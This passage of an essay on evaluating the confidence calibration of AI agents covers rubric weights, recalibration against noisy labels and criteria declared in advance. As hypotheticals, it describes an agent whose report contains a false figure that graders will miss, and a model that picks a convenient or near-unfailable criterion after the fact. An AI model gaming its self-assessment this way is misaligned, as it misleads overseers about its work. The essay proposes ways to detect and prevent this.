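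Evaluators can also use ranges when people disagree about how to weight the criteria in a rubric. The evaluator calculates the pass rate under every permitted set of weights and reports the lowest and highest. If these are 58% and 74%, an agent with 80% confidence is overconfident by 6 to 22 percentage points. Pan and colleagues recommend that an evaluator who wants a narrower range state the extra rule that produces it. They prove that restricting the weights never reverses a winner that the wider set already supported, so the evaluator can publish both results without contradiction. They also recommend checking separately how often the verdicts match those of the people whose judgment matters, because those people may reject a verdict that follows from the rubric.

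A range is justified only if the limits used to calculate it are. In the example, the range of 5 to 25 points depends on the limit of 20 verdicts. Without any limit, the agent's self-assessment error could be anywhere from −20 to 80 points.

### What recalibration leaves unexplained

Recalibration closes the gap whatever caused it (see the first section). Afterwards, the agent's average confidence in the 100 reports would be 55%, which matches the official pass rate but is 19 points below the share of reports that meet the agent's own criterion.

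In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) suggests that label errors do more harm in recalibration than in training. Hanada and Futami show how this harm can go unnoticed. They used photographs of animals and vehicles that each had three labels from ordinary people and a reference label from the original data set. They recalibrated a model's confidence in two ways.

| Recalibration | ECE against people's labels | ECE against reference labels |
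|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Fitted to people's labels | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| Fitted to corrected labels | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Someone with only the people's labels would have chosen the second row, even though it doubled the error against the reference labels. Treating the reference labels as correct is reasonable here, because whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle is hardly a matter of values. For research reports, both columns could be defensible standards, and no recalibration method could show which one to use.

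### Whether a model should predict its grader

One objection to this approach is that a capable model should be able to predict what graders want. Its training data includes many research reports and rubrics, so it could have predicted that graders would ask for sources. Users also care whether their work will be accepted. On this view, a model that predicts a pass and gets a fail is miscalibrated, even if the fail comes from a difference in standards.

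This is right about the second probability. The agent gave its reports a 76% chance of passing, and 55% passed. Nobody can guess every rule of an unfamiliar grader, but across many graders a well-calibrated model's estimates should be too low for lenient ones about as much as they are too high for strict ones. If the estimates are nearly always too high, the model should lower them.

The objection doesn't apply to the first probability. The agent gave its reports an 80% chance of being sound, and 74% were, so it was overconfident by 6 points regardless of what the graders thought about sources. To close the full 25-point gap by lowering this probability, it would have to express doubt about reports it correctly considered sound.

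Asking for the two probabilities separately matters most when the grader is wrong. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, an AI that knows the camera picture is fake should say that the diamond is almost certainly gone and that a person watching the screen will almost certainly think it is safe. An agent might also know that its report contains a false figure that graders will probably miss. It could give the report a 10% chance of being sound and an 85% chance of passing. An evaluator who asked only for the chance of passing would get an accurate prediction but wouldn't learn about the false figure.

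### Criteria chosen afterwards

Conversely, a model could excuse any failure by choosing a convenient criterion once it knows the result, as people do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts and compared them with events. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts commonly called their own failed forecasts near misses, but almost none made the same allowance for other people. Some said they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defenses, but this did not close the gap for the group he called hedgehogs, who tend to explain events through one big idea.

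To fix this, the model should state its criterion before it starts work, including the pass mark and the weights, in enough detail for the second panel to apply them. For example, the panel can check whether "the conclusion answers the question and follows from the evidence in the report", whereas "a useful report" is too vague to rule out excuses.

A model could still declare a criterion that it can hardly fail, such as producing a report of at least one page. Nearly all its work would then meet the criterion, and its self-assessment would look excellent. The evaluator can prevent this by asking graders, before the work begins, whether the criterion is defensible. Publishing the mismatch next to the self-assessment term would also expose this, since a very lax criterion makes the mismatch very large. Having the model apply its criterion to the same work under another author's name also helps,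 as in the experiments on apparent authorship.

Evaluators should also declare their own criteria in advance, since they could otherwise choose a pass mark that makes a model look good or bad. Michael and colleagues registered their plan before running their study and listed where they departed from it. For example, they scored LifeEval by the actual probability of success instead of by hit or miss. A model may have good reasons to revise its criterion partway through a long project. The evaluator can allow this if the model records the change before it receives any verdict, and can then report the results under both criteria.
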